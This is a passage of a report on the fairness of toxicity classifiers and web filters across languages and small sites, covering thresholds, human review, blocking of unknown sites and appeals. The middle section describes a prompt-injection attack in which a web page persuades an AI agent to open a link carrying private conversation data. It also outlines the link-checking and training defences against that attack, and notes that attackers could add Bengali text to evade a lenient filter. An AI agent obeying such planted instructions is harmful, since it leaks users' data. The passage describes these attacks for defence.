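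Group DRO generally has lower average accuracy than ordinary training, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). It is also sensitive to wrong labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell from 69.0% to 50.1% as the researchers made more of the labels wrong, while that of another method, AFR, fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%. This is probably because group DRO keeps raising the weight of examples it can't fit, including mislabelled ones. This sensitivity is a drawback in languages where annotators are scarce or often disagree.

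Reducing one type of error for a group can also increase the other. One method in *UNMASK* (2026) weakens a classifier's association between identity words and toxicity. This appears to have reduced false alarms on comments that mention a group but made the classifier miss more abuse aimed at that group.

Some reported improvements may be due to chance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines an approach that needs fewer resources, which tries many instructions for a language model and keeps the one that gives the best result for the lowest-scoring group. On CivilComments, the improvement was no larger than chance could produce. In a multilingual test, results for Amharic did improve, but the worst-group score did not show this because a different language now scored lowest. None of the four improvements for specific groups carried over to another model.

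### Separate thresholds

An operator can keep the same model and change the score at which it blocks a page. In an invented example, a school network is willing to block 2% of harmless pages in both English and Bengali. It runs the filter on 1,000 harmless pages in each language and sets each threshold just below the 20th-highest score, which gives 0.62 for English and 0.88 for Bengali. With the English threshold, the filter would have blocked 150 of the Bengali pages instead of 20.

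To measure how much more harmful content the filter misses at the higher threshold, the school also needs harmful Bengali pages. Suppose it has 50, and the filter catches 45 of them at a threshold of 0.62 but only 30 at 0.88. Recall drops from 90% to 60%, though with so few pages the true recall at 0.88 could be anywhere from 45% to 74%.

Setting a threshold takes a lot of data. If the school had used 100 harmless Bengali pages and allowed two to be blocked, the true false-alarm rate could be from 0.2% to 7%. With 1,000 pages and the same 2% blocked, the range is about 1.2% to 3.1%. Harmful pages are scarcer, so the school can often control false alarms without knowing how many harmful pages the filter misses.

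Even large datasets can contain few comments about some groups. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) uses a test set of 20,000 English comments, of which only 83 are about Jewish people and 129 about gay and lesbian people. It reports no results for groups with fewer than 50 comments, such as Hindus. About 8% of all comments in the dataset are toxic, and at that rate about seven of the 83 comments about Jewish people would be toxic.

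Pages used to set a threshold should not also be training examples, because a model's scores on text it has seen are misleading. *HaloGuard 1.0* held back from training 10% of the examples in major languages and up to 70% in the languages with the fewest resources. But those held-back examples are translations, and a threshold that suits translated text may not suit text originally written in the language.

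A new threshold can't help if harmful and harmless items get similar scores, as happened with Hindi hate speech in tests by Sabadin and colleagues. Tasawong and colleagues found that all the guards they examined, including their own, had trouble separating sensitive prompts from clearly safe or clearly harmful ones.

Attackers can also exploit separate thresholds. If the filter is more lenient in Bengali, an attacker could add enough Bengali to a page to change its detected language.

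### Passing uncertain cases on

A filter can decide the easy cases itself and send the rest to a larger model or a person. Vörös and colleagues suggest using their small model as a first check before slower software examines a page's HTML or images.

In the TikTok study, human labels cost about 8 cents each and GPT-5.2 labels about a tenth of a cent. At those prices, a platform that checks 100,000 posts a day and sends 5% of them for labeling would pay roughly $415 a day for human labels or $5 for GPT-5.2 labels. Trained moderators who know a rare language may cost much more than crowdworkers.

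The crowdworkers took about ten seconds per comment, judging by the hours the researchers paid for. That is too slow for someone waiting for a web page to open, even if a worker is free to start immediately. Larger models that open the site, such as Muse Glimmer, can be even slower.

The filter also has to identify uncertain cases. Many classifiers assign high confidence to wrong answers, and cheap training labels seem to make this worse. Hakimi and colleagues measured the share of each classifier's errors made with over 90% confidence.

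| Source of training labels | Errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| People | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21–39% |

If a platform had people review everything classified with less than 90% confidence, they would see at least 86% of the errors made by the classifiers trained on human labels, but as few as 61% of the errors made by those trained on Qwen's labels. A developer who saves money by using Qwen's labels may therefore catch a smaller share of errors through human review.

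Every version of the classifier misjudges some comments. One reads "we take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by an emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, a term for the idea that immigrants should adopt the majority's culture. The sarcasm could be aimed at tolerance or at *Leitkultur*. Classifiers trained on labels from people, from GPT-5.2 and from Qwen all gave the same wrong answer, with 88% to 94% confidence. These comments came from the same source and period as the training data, so confidence could be an even less reliable sign of accuracy on an unfamiliar platform.

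Asking a model the same question several times can give a better estimate of its uncertainty. To label their training data, Tasawong and colleagues had a language model reason about each prompt ten times and used the share of votes for each label. This was over 100 times slower than a single pass by a guard that reasons before answering, so they used it only to prepare data. An operator could instead send reviewers everything unfamiliar, such as all posts in languages with few training examples, whatever the score. That would catch confident errors, but reviewers would have to read many more harmless posts.

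### Blocking unknown sites or asking first

Many workplace and school filters put unlabelled sites in a category called "uncategorised" or "unknown". The administrator can allow these sites, block them or show a warning that the user has to click through.

Blocking every unlabelled site is more disruptive when a filter has labelled fewer sites. In Vallina and colleagues' 2019 data, blocking everything OpenDNS had not labelled would have stopped about 420 known pornography and gambling sites, along with about 3.7 million of the 4.4 million hostnames. FortiGuard had labelled nearly everything, so the same rule would have blocked far fewer sites.

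The true benefit is probably larger, because new harmful sites are less likely to have a label than well-known ones. The burden on users is also smaller than one would expect from the number of sites, since most people seldom visit unlabelled sites. The owners of new and small sites bear most of the burden.

AI agents raise a different problem, because opening a link can itself leak data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of a page that persuades an agent to open an address ending in "collect?data=" followed by private data. The attacker can then read that data in the site's logs.

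OpenAI checks whether a link's exact address is in an index of public addresses, kept by a separate crawler with no access to users' conversations. If it is, the agent can open the link automatically. If not, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites but decided against it because a trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and frequent warnings about ordinary sites may train people to click through them.

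This approach disadvantages small sites less than a list of trusted domains does. An address passes only if the crawler has seen it, whether it belongs to the rabbit breeder or a famous newspaper. But crawlers tend to visit small sites less often, so new pages there may take longer to be indexed. Until then, an agent that tries another site may send the visitor to a competitor. OpenAI's post gives no figures on how often this happens.

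OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a narrower rule, which applies when the system detects that an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the step and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI calls these cases rare, so users should see fewer warnings than if every unknown site needed approval.

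Neither check stops an agent from following harmful instructions on a page it opens, even an indexed one, so OpenAI combines the checks with other defences. Anthropic trains Claude to resist prompt injections by placing them in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for refusing to follow them. This training puts no extra burden on unknown sites, but the company's results don't show whether it works equally well on unusual pages or in other languages.

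### Appeals and reclassification

A site's owner or a user can appeal to have a label corrected. Appeals can be quick, as one was for Immich's developers, but single cases like theirs don't show how long the owner of a small shop would typically wait.

The owner first has to notice the problem, which delays the correction. The owner may then have to appeal to several services, because each keeps its own labels. Even then, the correction may not last, as Immich's developers found.

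Appeals would be more useful if filter makers used the results as training data. Each successful appeal supplies a harmless page that the filter wrongly flagged, which is the kind of example a detector trained on popular sites lacks. Reviewers would still have to check each case, since the owner of a phishing site can appeal too. The examples would also come mostly from people who knew how to complain. Appeals can't do much about harmful pages that filters miss, and they are little use against crawl filters, because site owners never see those filters' mistakes.

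### How the remedies fit the four views

Some remedies suit more than one view, depending on how an operator uses them. Human review, for example, fits the exposure view if reviewers start with the most-viewed posts, and the caution view if they start with unfamiliar sites.

| Remedy | View it fits best | Evidence on rare content |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from a larger model | Transfer, with a list for popular sites | Tested on unseen websites, but only from their addresses |
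| Examples from native speakers | Local | Tested in many languages, but without an equal-cost comparison for harmful content in a low-resource one |
| Training for the worst-served group | Local | Mostly English comments grouped by identity, with little on languages and nothing on small sites |
| Separate thresholds | Local | The data needed is easy to calculate, but the gain on small sites or in rare languages is unmeasured |
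| Passing uncertain cases on | Exposure or caution | Confident errors measured on German comments from a familiar source |
| Blocking unknown sites or asking first | Caution | Coverage measured in 2019, but not how much new harm a block stops |
| Appeals | Local, since owners know their own sites | Individual cases only |
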